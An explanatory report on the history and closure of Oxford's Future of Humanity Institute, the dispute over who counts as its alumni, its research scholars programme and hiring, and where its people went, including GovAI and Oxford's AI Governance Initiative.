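# Where Future of Humanity Institute Researchers Went: AI Companies, Government and Policy Bodies

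## What the Future of Humanity Institute was and who counts as its alumni

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term future and the dangers that could cut it short. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. It was part of the Faculty of Philosophy but also drew on computer science, mathematics and economics. People who worked there have since moved into AI companies, governments, think tanks and biosecurity organisations, and admirers often credit FHI with what they went on to do. Whether that credit is fair depends partly on who counts as an FHI alumnus.

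Bostrom's central concern was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. In a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", he argued that the future could hold so many worthwhile lives that any delay in spreading through the universe wastes an enormous number of them. He concluded that anyone who cares about the total should still put safety ahead of speed, because extinction would eliminate all of those future lives and delay only a tiny fraction. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, writes in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that "Astronomical Waste" set off much of FHI's thinking on longtermism, the view that protecting the wellbeing of future people matters as much as protecting that of people alive now.

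Longtermism overlaps with effective altruism, a research field and a community of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of Bostrom's early hires, helped found effective altruism. In FHI's work on AI, alignment means making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and AI governance means the rules, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use AI. FHI came to treat governance as a separate problem because a technical solution to safety has no effect until somebody adopts it.

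### From three researchers to about forty staff

FHI's first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Only a small part went to FHI, enough to pay a few people for three years. Sandberg puts the initial grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, with another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 through a programme on future technology. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the School's direct funding ended in 2012, so it presumably counts that programme separately.

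In the early years, Bostrom worked with three other salaried researchers. They took on conventional academic work, partly for the funding, including an EU project on the ethics of human enhancement from 2006 to 2008 and later research on risk modelling paid for by the reinsurance company Amlin. They also wrote about asteroid impacts, nuclear war, nanotechnology and other global catastrophes, a subject that was not an established academic field.

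AI became FHI's main focus almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole book. While Bostrom was still writing, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The book was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, became a bestseller, and brought FHI far more money than it had received before.

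FHI used that money to let its people form their own groups, and five lines of work matter most for what its alumni did later. The macrostrategy researchers studied how present-day actions might affect humanity's long-term future. They looked especially for what Bostrom called crucial considerations, facts or arguments that would overturn a plan rather than just adjust it. The technical AI safety researchers worked on alignment and began publishing at mainstream AI conferences, in part because practitioners doubted there was any real science in the subject. Allan Dafoe came in 2017 to set up an AI governance team, which became FHI's largest and left the university in 2021 as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A biosecurity team worked on engineered pathogens and took part in meetings of the UN Biological Weapons Convention, then turned to COVID-19 in early 2020. In FHI's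 later years, Robert Long led a small programme on digital minds, which covered whether AI systems could be sentient and how to respond in ethics and policy.

Sandberg says FHI peaked in the years just before the pandemic, when it had around 40 staff, not counting interns, summer fellows and academic visitors.

### The closure and the dispute over its causes

FHI closed in April 2024, after more than three years of restrictions from the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising starting in 2020, with occasional exceptions that FHI had to negotiate, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. People agree on these dates but disagree about who was at fault for the closure.

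In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Its staff jokingly measured these in a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. Carrick Flynn, who worked in FHI's administration, wrote that he had sent and received that many to get one small grant into FHI's account after the university had already accepted it. He was commenting on Pablo's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post that shared Sandberg's report, and he concluded that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." FHI's finances partly support him, since the institute was shrinking while it had millions of pounds in the bank. It had won a £13.3 million grant in 2018, but Sandberg reports that a large part of it went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires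 and then stopped them.

Oxford has said very little about closing FHI. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on that basis to close the institute. A statement to the student newspaper Cherwell called this a "difficult decision". Both statements praised the institute's contribution, but neither gave a reason for the closure. Ough reports in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his 2025 book on people who work against catastrophes, that Bostrom said the university had told him it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him.

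In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, and many outsiders suspected that the controversy contributed to FHI's closure. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the affair had anything to do with the closure and was told no. The timing supports this for the freeze, which began more than two years before the email surfaced. A participant in the forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had advised on a review of FHI's position before the controversy, said its relations with the university were already "highly dysfunctional" then. The affair may still have reduced sympathy for FHI when the faculty decided about contracts later in 2023, but there is no direct evidence either way.

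Some of the sharpest criticism of FHI comes from people who worked there. Before the freeze, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh dealt with the faculty for four years as an FHI administrator. He now directs a programme on AI at Cambridge and sits on the board of GovAI. He wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was probably the largest single cause of the outcome. The offences that Ough collected are small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and one person forgot to cancel a SIM card bought for a guest, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who ran FHI's scheme for early-career researchers, made a more serious complaint when he resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated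 badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's standing in the university.

Sandberg, who mostly takes FHI's side, concedes much of this. Under the heading "Where we failed" he says that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would react to its messages. He adds that FHI kept its early informal structure after outgrowing it, and that the attempt to replace it "somewhat failed".

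Bureaucracy alone therefore doesn't explain FHI's closure. The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford centre for big-picture research under the same faculty, outlasted FHI. Ough calls it less zany and "more academically legible". The faculty evidently tolerated the subject matter for a time, but seems to have been unable to accommodate the way FHI worked. This is an inference, and almost everything known about the faculty's motives comes from people on the other side of the quarrel. Several FHI staff say relations got worse under Chris Timpson, who became faculty chair in 2018 and declined to comment to Ough.

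### Who counts as an alumnus

FHI let many kinds of people through its doors, and the word "alumni" blurs them. Three classes keep them apart.

Employed alumni held a paid research or operations post at FHI. Operations staff belong in this class as much as researchers because, according to Sandberg, most of the really successful ones joined the discussions and helped write papers. People could also move between classes. Flynn, who had a Yale law degree, started as a volunteer doing basic office work before he had a paid job.

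Programme alumni came through the Research Scholars Programme, which from 2018 gave early-career researchers two-year paid posts, or through FHI's doctoral scholarships and summer fellowships. The research scholars were also salaried, but they fit better in this group because FHI took them on to learn and find a direction, not to fill a fixed research job. Programme alumni did not necessarily agree with FHI. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps "even harmful for understanding and acting on global risk".

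Affiliates had looser ties to FHI, as research associates, interns or visitors. The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate, is a typical case. His ideas about extraterrestrial life appear throughout FHI's work on that subject, but he never depended on FHI for a career.

Whether Leopold Aschenbrenner counts as an FHI alumnus depends on whether interns are included. If they are, he would rank near the top of any list of influential alumni. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and then founded an investment firm that bets on advanced AI. Fortune (2025) reported that some investors credited his essays and early bets with unusual foresight, while critics thought his ideas were well packaged but not especially new. His only documented tie to FHI is a parenthetical remark in Sandberg's report that he was "then interning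 at FHI" when he and the economist Philip Trammell modelled how economic growth affects existential risk.

That work could also be credited to the Global Priorities Institute, which published the resulting paper, *Existential risk and growth*, in its working paper series. The short biography on Aschenbrenner's website mentions his research at that institute, his time at OpenAI and his firm, but not FHI. If only former employees count as alumni, he is not one. Including programme alumni probably doesn't change that, unless his internship was one of the formal summer fellowships, and Sandberg does not say whether it was. If affiliates count, FHI's alumni include Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher and later a well-known investor, though the evidence linking him to the Global Priorities Institute is stronger.

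### What the available lists leave out

FHI does not seem to have published a complete list of its former staff, scholars and affiliates. The unofficial *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* aims to record only research fellows and leaders, so it leaves out operations staff, scholars and interns. Even the early researchers are hard to count. The timeline has four joining during 2006, while Sandberg remembers three salaried posts in the early years. Both may be right, if one of the four arrived late or drew a salary from elsewhere. LessWrong, a discussion site with old ties to FHI, has a short list of people that includes Hanson, an associate, alongside Bostrom and Sandberg, who were on the payroll. Ough writes that "dozens of FHI alumni" now work in leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. That may well be true, but he doesn't list them, so a reader cannot tell how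 many were employees and how many spent a summer there.

There is no register of FHI alumni in circulation, only a set of well-known names, and such a set would make almost any institution look good. The first problem is that the true totals do not appear to be public, so we can't calculate what share of alumni hold influential posts. To use invented figures, suppose that twenty do. If FHI employed eighty people over its nineteen years, that is one in four, a remarkable rate. If four hundred people passed through as staff, scholars, interns and visitors, it is one in twenty, which a good graduate programme might match. Somebody who left research in 2012, or who does useful work that journalists don't cover, goes unnoticed and so isn't counted among the alumni at all.

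A less obvious bias is that famous people tend to be counted as alumni on the basis of weaker ties to FHI. Ough writes that Jan Leike helped to create a central method for training language models "after a period at FHI", and the book chapter adds Paul Christiano to the same sentence. Neither text specifies what post either man held, and few readers would think to ask about researchers so prominent. People tend to remember an internship only if the intern later became famous. A list built from memory will therefore tend to include successful people under the broadest definition of an alumnus, but less successful people only if they held a proper job at FHI.

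## How the institute recruited researchers and how they left

A hiring round gives a fairer sample of alumni than a list of well-known names because it includes everyone who joined together, whatever they did afterwards. FHI released enough information to try this for its training schemes. The organisers of two schemes reported how many people applied, and when the first research scholars finished in 2020, FHI announced where most of them were going. Its ordinary research posts are harder to study because FHI doesn't seem to have published how many people applied for them.

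### Staff posts on short contracts

Bostrom told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially", and for a willingness to work on problems with no settled method. People already doing suitable research could apply to become researchers, research fellows or senior research fellows, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Open Positions at FHI*. The jobs carried no teaching duties and the contracts were short; Sandberg puts them at two or three years. FHI's 2016 advert, *The Future of Humanity Institute is hiring*, offered a research project manager a two-year contract.

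Sandberg explains that firing people at Oxford is close to impossible. FHI wanted to take chances on people who might not work out, and short contracts limited the risk.

FHI had less freedom over whom to hire. In the early years, faculty members from outside FHI sat on the appointment panels, and some recruits had to show that they could produce work ordinary academics would recognise. Sandberg says FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers whose discipline belonged to another faculty. He adds that the demand for conventional credentials sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. FHI also had to follow the Oxford pay scale. Its staff were therefore people whom both Bostrom and the university could accept, a narrower group than the people Bostrom wanted.

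### The Research Scholars Programme

FHI started the Research Scholars Programme in 2018 because its job adverts kept attracting people whom Sandberg describes as too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. Cotton-Barratt directed the programme, and Open Philanthropy funded it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, became FHI's most important funder. It listed Cotton-Barratt's training programme among the biggest items when it announced its large 2018 award to FHI, along with biosecurity and AI governance, and made part of the award conditional on successful hiring.

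Scholars had a great deal of freedom. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) described the scheme on its page for applicants, *Research Scholars Programme*, as somewhere between a research degree and a fellowship. Scholars could sign up for supervised six-week projects four times a year, and in the second year they took on a larger project lasting three to six months. Each met an adviser every fortnight and chose an advisory board for quarterly reviews. Most of the remaining time was their own. They had to do some research, but FHI also encouraged them to advise governments, write software or run courses, and was happy for them to leave part-way through if a better opportunity came up.

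The Future of Humanity Institute's early 2019 advert, *Senior Research Scholar*, offered £32,236 to £36,609 a year on a 24-month contract, with any extension dependent on funding. The grade was for people with research experience. Applicants needed a master's degree, and a doctorate was desirable but not required.

FHI discouraged people who already had a clear long-term plan from applying, and suggested that they might be better off starting a PhD with specialists. Other applicants had to submit a statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words listing questions they were curious about and projects that might be valuable for the world. For two of the projects, they also had to explain how they would proceed and what worried them most about the idea. Those who passed this stage did a trial task and then an interview.

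The programme's project manager collected scholars' views in a 2020 forum post, *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*. A commenter on the post relayed an organiser's explanation that some otherwise good applicants failed because they described the value of their ideas too narrowly and left out the long term, while others seemed overconfident and ignored the obstacles.

The first of those mistakes shows that FHI chose people partly because they already thought about the long-term future. Such people might well have gone into AI policy or biosecurity without its help. This is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes from whom an institution picks rather than what it does for them. But FHI also favoured people who had not settled on a direction, so it had more room to influence their careers than those of senior researchers who arrived with an agenda.

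### How hard it was to get in

The project manager gave approximate application numbers in the same discussion.

| Intake | Applicants | Started | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scholars, first cohort (2018) | about 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Research scholars, second cohort | about 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Research scholars, third cohort | not given | 8 planned | n/a |
| Summer fellowship, 2019 | about 90 | 11 | 12% |
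| Summer fellowship, 2020 | about 300 | 27 | 9% |

The shares count only people who started. A few others declined offers, so FHI's acceptance rate was slightly higher. In the first two cohorts combined, 19 of roughly 400 applicants started, or just under 5%. If three others had declined offers, for example, FHI would have accepted 5.5% of applicants.

The summer figures combine fellowships from two organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism community, ran the 2019 fellowship with help from FHI research scholars. FHI calls the 2020 fellowship its first, so the eleven fellows of 2019 are not, strictly speaking, FHI alumni. The 27 fellows of 2020 are, but they spent only six weeks with FHI, online because of the pandemic. Counting them as alumni alongside scholars who had two years in the office uses the word very loosely.

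FHI seems to have recruited many scholars it did not already know. A member of the selection committee recalled that just under half of the successful scholars were unknown to everyone on the committee before they applied. That member had spoken only once with about half of the others. If these proportions hold for all 19 scholars, around nine were strangers, five were slight acquaintances and five were better known to the committee. A scholar from the first cohort, who had worked at an effective altruist organisation for two years, had never heard of four of the other eight and knew none of them even moderately well.

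Both accounts are recollections by insiders, who were commenting on a post that also advertised the programme. They make it unlikely that FHI recruited only people it already knew, but they don't show whether being known helped. That depends on how many of the unsuccessful applicants the committee knew. Suppose it knew 40 of the 400 applicants and took ten of them. Acquaintances would then have had a 25% chance of being accepted and strangers 2.5%, even though strangers made up nearly half of the intake. The 40 is an invented figure, and the true one may be much larger, in which case the advantage would shrink or disappear.

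### Doctoral scholarships and shorter visits

FHI also paid for doctorates. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight scholarships to students starting in 2019-20, with full funding, a desk at FHI and the option to join the Research Scholars Programme. Candidates first had to win a place in an Oxford department, and FHI then invited applications from those the departments recommended. An acceptance rate for the scholarships would therefore not be comparable with the rates above, because Oxford had already turned away most of the weaker candidates. According to Sandberg, the students came from nearly every academic division of the university, including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology.

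This arrangement makes it hard to say whether FHI trained doctoral students or only sponsored them. The students had supervisors in their departments, and many would have come to Oxford anyway. FHI gave them funding and colleagues, but it deserves less credit than the departments for their technical education.

The institute also took people for shorter periods. It offered an AI alignment fellowship of at least three months and a three-month fellowship in AI governance. Academic visitors could stay for a few days to a year if an FHI researcher was excited to host them.

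Open Philanthropy continued to fund early-career researchers at FHI after 2018. In February 2020 it recommended $939,263 for new doctoral positions, and in May about $1.6 million to hire future research scholars. In 2021 it recommended another $3.1 million over two years for FHI's early-career programmes. The three grants came to more than $5.6 million, but by the time of the last one FHI was no longer free to hire.

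### Leaving at the end of a contract

Sandberg estimates that "maybe about 30%" of the people who took a job at FHI received an offer to extend their first contract. He is guessing from memory and doesn't say whether the figure includes the research scholars.

The estimate implies high turnover. If the 40 or so staff of FHI's peak years had contracts averaging two and a half years, 16 contracts would have ended each year, and about 11 people would have left without an offer to stay. The calculation is rough because some staff had been there for a decade or more and others resigned early. Even so, people would have left FHI regularly without any company or government recruiting them away.

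Sandberg sees this as a strength. He says the short contracts selected for people who loved the intellectual work and put off careerists. But the same policy makes it harder to treat the success of alumni as evidence of FHI's good judgement. If seven in ten got no offer, some of the people admirers cite as FHI's successes may be people it chose not to keep. Sandberg names nobody, so readers cannot check how many.

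### The hiring freeze and the last departures

The freeze reached the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in late 2020, while it was recruiting its third cohort of scholars. FHI had advertised about eight salaried places starting in spring 2021, with interviews planned for 6 to 8 October 2020. Ough reports that the freeze covered new scholars as well as new staff, but it is unclear how many of these places were filled. FHI also announced on its *Summer Research Fellowship* page that it would not take applications in 2021. It gave no reason there, and the pandemic alone could have led to that decision.

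A hiring freeze especially damages an institute that relies on short contracts. The faculty didn't have to dismiss anyone, because people left on their own schedule and FHI could not replace them. If FHI had started with 40 staff, hired no one and kept 30% of them when their contracts ended, it would have had 12 left within about three years.

Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He had shared his critical letter only with FHI staff and some allies, but it eventually reached the Faculty of Philosophy through someone else. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year". If he is right, the letter, which was meant to improve FHI's management, made it harder for FHI to recover from the freeze.

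By June 2022, FHI had as many staff as in 2017. Tanya Singh left that month after five years in senior operations roles, during which she sometimes worked 22-hour days. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator.

The freeze explains only part of the decline, because GovAI's departure in 2021 would have reduced the headcount sharply on its own. But GovAI left to escape the faculty's restrictions, so the two causes are hard to separate. Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of lead researchers and especially of junior ones. He also acknowledges that the people who left built "an impressive alumni network" and a set of new nonprofits. The faculty's restrictions probably led some researchers to move to other organisations earlier than they otherwise would have.

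The last researchers left abruptly. In March 2024, a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer.

### Ten scholars who left in 2020

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars*, from just before the freeze, is the clearest record of where a group of FHI people went. In it, FHI announced the plans of the first scholars to complete the programme. Ten were leaving that autumn. Eight agreed to let FHI name their destinations, and the other two did not want to make their plans public. The first cohort had only nine members, so at least one of the ten must have joined separately or left a later cohort early.

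| Scholar | Next step in autumn 2020 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team, while finishing an Oxford doctorate | FHI post |
| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher in FHI's AI safety team | FHI post |
| Max Daniel | Project manager of the Research Scholars Programme | FHI post |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Doctorate in autonomous intelligent machines at Oxford, with an FHI affiliation | Doctorate |
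| Ashwin Acharya | Research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Washington think tank |
| Carina Prunkl | Postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI | University ethics institute |
| Ozzie Gooen | Running the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute on a $200,000 grant | New nonprofit |
| Xavier Tierney | Master's degree in economics at the London School of Economics | Master's degree |

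Five of the eight stayed at the University of Oxford, three of them at FHI. Three out of ten matches Sandberg's estimate for contract extensions, but these were different jobs and the group is too small to confirm anything. None of the eight went straight to an AI company or a government. Bajgar came closest, with a doctorate funded jointly by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and a British research council.

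This list supports the conclusion that the programme mainly supplied researchers to FHI and universities only as of 2020. The three scholars who stayed at FHI all had to move on by the time it closed, and Nelson went on to further work on biosecurity policy. Bajgar and Tierney had left to study, which gave little indication of where they would work afterwards.

Acharya stayed in the field of his first job, which was at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET studies how technologies such as AI affect national security, and he worked there on research policy and patterns in scientific publishing. He later worked with RAND, a large American policy research organisation, and with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a smaller think tank, according to AI Frontiers' *Ashwin Acharya*. By August 2025 he was an independent researcher. That month, he and Delaney warned in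 *The Hidden AI Frontier* about powerful AI systems that companies use internally before the public can see them.

Ashwin Acharya's time at FHI may have made him a stronger candidate for that first policy job, but so may his earlier work at CSET. His CSET staff biography, *Ashwin Acharya*, mentions a previous summer there, when he co-wrote an analysis of how much the Chinese government spends on AI research. CSET therefore already knew his work when it hired him.

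Prunkl left FHI for the Oxford ethics institute and then became an assistant professor at Utrecht, where she advised bodies including the UK Ministry of Defence, according to Utrecht University's *Dr. Carina Prunkl*. She already had two physics degrees and an Oxford doctorate in philosophy, so she could have pursued an academic career without FHI. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, introduced her on its podcast as a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. She was also lead writer of the International AI Safety Report published that February, which Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the largest global collaboration on AI safety. Even an up-to-date list of her employers in 2026 would omit that role and show only a move from one research institute to another.

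## GovAI, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and university posts

Most people left FHI one at a time, when a contract ended or a better job came up. But the AI governance team left together in 2021 and became GovAI, which now has more staff than FHI had at its peak. Toby Ord, one of FHI's best-known researchers, works at the AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) at the Oxford Martin School. The staff and research of GovAI and AIGI overlap only partly with FHI's.

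### How a whole team moved

GovAI traces its history to the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which began at Yale in 2016. Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, was a founding member. In 2017, Allan Dafoe launched the Governance of AI Program at FHI, which gave the project an Oxford base and colleagues who already took advanced AI seriously. The program became the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018.

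That year Dafoe published a research agenda for the field, and Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's AI capabilities that, according to Sandberg, corrected several common misconceptions about competition with the United States. Other members proposed a "windfall clause", a mechanism for spreading the profits of advanced AI beyond a few companies. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. According to GovAI's summary, they concluded that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical".

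GovAI said in 2021 that the immediate cause of the team's departure was a senior role for Dafoe at DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and the centre's status within the university depended on his own. GovAI added that it had already considered setting up a nonprofit, largely because the administrative overhead would be much lower, and that most of its members worked outside Oxford. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's bureaucracy.

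The two accounts are compatible. GovAI's announcement did not mention the hiring freeze, but GovAI had good reason to be tactful, since several of the people it hoped to take with it still needed the university's approval. Its 2021 annual report described greater flexibility in hiring and fundraising as a particularly significant result of leaving. Dafoe's new job probably determined when the team left, and the freeze must have made it harder to justify staying.

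The announcement named five FHI people as likely to be closely involved, and all five had a role when GovAI relaunched later that year. Garfinkel became acting director, Alexis Carlier head of strategy and Anne le Roux operations manager. Toby Shevlane was about to join as a research fellow, and Ord sat on the advisory board. The separation from FHI was gradual; according to GovAI, Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and the new nonprofit worked from the same building.

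GovAI kept its mission, most of its research, and the fellowship for newcomers to the field that it had already been running inside FHI. Its biggest funder also stayed the same. GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a wiki entry last edited in July 2022, credits Open Philanthropy with nearly $3 million of GovAI's funding to that date, and two other funders with a little under $800,000 between them. On those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about four-fifths of the money.

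The GovAI team lost its formal place at Oxford and the university's legal and financial administration. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an established charity, became its fiscal sponsor, acting as its legal home and handling its money. GovAI became a fully separate legal entity only in 2024.

Dafoe's job at DeepMind also created a conflict of interest, because GovAI had announced that he would continue as its co-leader. A commenter asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies, which was on its research agenda, when DeepMind's parent company had so much to lose from strict rules. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decisions, and that it wanted a board without a majority from any one of industry, policy or academia. It said at the relaunch that it did not take money from private companies.

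Dafoe took the advisory title of president and left the board in 2024. GovAI still lists him as an affiliate. It gives AI companies feedback on their safety policies and trains people those companies hire, so potential conflicts of interest extend beyond Dafoe. The funders it names for 2025 are philanthropic funds and individual donors.

### GovAI in 2026

GovAI's *Team* page listed 60 people in November 2026. Garfinkel is executive director and Georg Arndt is chief of staff. John Halstead directs research, Valerie Belu directs the training programmes, and Katherine Gilmore heads operations. Markus Anderljung, formerly director of policy and research, is now principal researcher.

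Half of these six worked at FHI. Garfinkel headed its AI governance team, Arndt was a project manager there, and Anderljung worked for GovAI when it was still part of the institute. Halstead co-wrote a 2017 report for the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, but that tie is too loose to count. The FHI share of senior posts has fallen slightly since GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which listed Garfinkel, Arndt and Anderljung among five senior leaders. Of the five people who now hold director-level or equivalent posts, only Garfinkel and Arndt came from FHI.

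Below that level, few staff remain from the team that relaunched in 2021. That team had eleven members, counting Dafoe as president and Shevlane, who had yet to start. Four are still on the staff, three are affiliates, and four no longer appear on the page. None of the other 56 current staff were on that team.

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before. At that year's exchange rates this was about £9 million, or two-thirds of the 2018 grant that FHI never managed to spend in full. About 60% went on staff and 20% on premises, including a new London office that replaced the Oxford one in April 2025. GovAI planned to open another office in Washington and to expand its research team by 25 to 50% during 2026.

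GovAI is no longer part of a university, so it has to do its own administrative and support work. Judging by job titles, about 23 of the 60 people on its staff list work in operations, recruitment, communications, events, legal affairs or executive support, including five who handle hiring or the systems for it. Another 27 have research titles, but 17 of them are scholars or visitors, which leaves about ten longer-term research staff.

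Their work is mostly practical. One team studies how AI companies manage risk, including how outsiders could check whether a company follows its own safety policy. Another estimates how AI might help people carry out attacks. Luca Righetti, who started that team, published a model of bioterrorism in December 2025 that uses the results of AI capability tests to estimate risk. He supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%.

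Righetti estimated 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records gave similar middle estimates, though all were very uncertain. The figures are therefore most useful for comparing assumptions, and a reader who doubts the ten-point increase can substitute another.

Other researchers work on economics. Amelia Michael compared the costs of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found them about the same. She concluded that American companies probably have other reasons for building in the Emirates. GovAI staff also take part directly in policymaking. Anderljung, for example, helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair.

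### Training and placing people

GovAI's main training scheme is a three-month fellowship in which people who are new to the field or moving from a related one carry out a supervised project. The fellowship has grown faster than the rest of the organisation. The table draws on the 2025 report and GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at year end | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
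| Spending | n/a | $6.07m | $11.9m |
| Fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Applications | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Fellows per 100 applications | 3.6 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The staff figures include visiting researchers. The number of fellows for 2023 is calculated from GovAI's statement that the 2024 intake was 50% larger. For 2025, the body of the report gives 81 fellows and the director's introduction gives 74, but the difference hardly affects the last row. Entry is now about ten times as competitive as it was for FHI's Research Scholars Programme, where just under 5% of applicants started. Applications rose fourteenfold in one year, and many probably came from people who had little expectation of getting in, so competition among serious candidates may have grown much less.

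About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, according to GovAI. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or different fields. If that rate holds for the 81 fellows of 2025, about 49 will have longer-term jobs in the field a year after they finish. That would be more than twice the 19 people who started in the first two cohorts of FHI's programme. Fellows from 2024 and 2025 went to government bodies including the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the US Department of Commerce, think tanks such as RAND, and companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

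GovAI also offers one-year posts to research scholars, and had 15 of them in 2025. It supports temporary postings to bodies such as the UK's technology department and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy. Some of its alumni have started their own organisations. GovAI now recruits people to do this, offering a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders.

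It is much harder to say how many of these people would have found similar work without GovAI. In its first full alumni survey, in 2024, the average respondent thought the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. But respondents had reason to be grateful, and they could only guess at the careers they would otherwise have had. There is also likely a strong selection effect, since GovAI takes fewer than one applicant in 200. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative, but GovAI does not appear to have published one.

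Several programmes can also claim the same person. ERA, another training scheme, lists Claire Dennis as a 2023 fellow in its *Alumni outcomes*, and she has also co-written several papers for GovAI. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, an outside analysis of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships including GovAI's and ERA's, found that over 10% of fellows later did another fellowship. Adding up each programme's successes would therefore count some people twice, as would adding GovAI's alumni to FHI's total.

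### AIGI and Toby Ord

Oxford closed FHI but still hosts research on AI governance. The AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) belongs to the Oxford Martin School, which funded FHI's first years and is part of the Social Sciences Division, separate from the Faculty of Philosophy. AIGI seems to have started in 2024 or earlier, since in November 2025 it announced the return of its annual social (AIGI, 2025). It calls Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations, its director, while *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls him co-director. Trager is also GovAI's international governance lead.

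Trager doesn't seem to be an FHI alumnus. He was on GovAI's team when it relaunched outside the university, and neither centre mentions an earlier post at FHI. Ord is the clear FHI alumnus at AIGI. He became a research fellow at FHI in 2014 and a senior research fellow in 2019, and stayed until it closed. While there he wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers. He was a senior researcher at AIGI by early 2025.

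At AIGI, Ord has turned from existential risk in general to the economics of AI progress. For years, developers improved language models mainly by using more computing power in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In a series of essays in 2025, Ord examined the slowdown of this approach and developers' turn to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. He concluded that gains from scaling up reinforcement learning might soon level off too. AI systems have kept improving rapidly since then, but this doesn't refute him, because his conclusion was about using more computing power, and better algorithms can sustain progress without it.

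Ord also wrote a paper for GovAI on what changes for regulators when companies spend more computing power on running a model, not just training it. He sat on GovAI's board until at least the end of 2025 but is not on the November 2026 list of directors.

AIGI's 2025 newsletter described eight staff and senior advisers by name, of whom only Ord has a documented FHI post. One of its eleven new affiliates, Janvi Ahuja, is a doctoral student who models infectious diseases and had a place at FHI. AIGI still listed FHI as one of her two institutions in November 2025, more than 18 months after FHI closed. Short biographies can leave out old jobs, so others may also have worked at FHI. Even so, AIGI looks like a new centre that hired one prominent FHI researcher.

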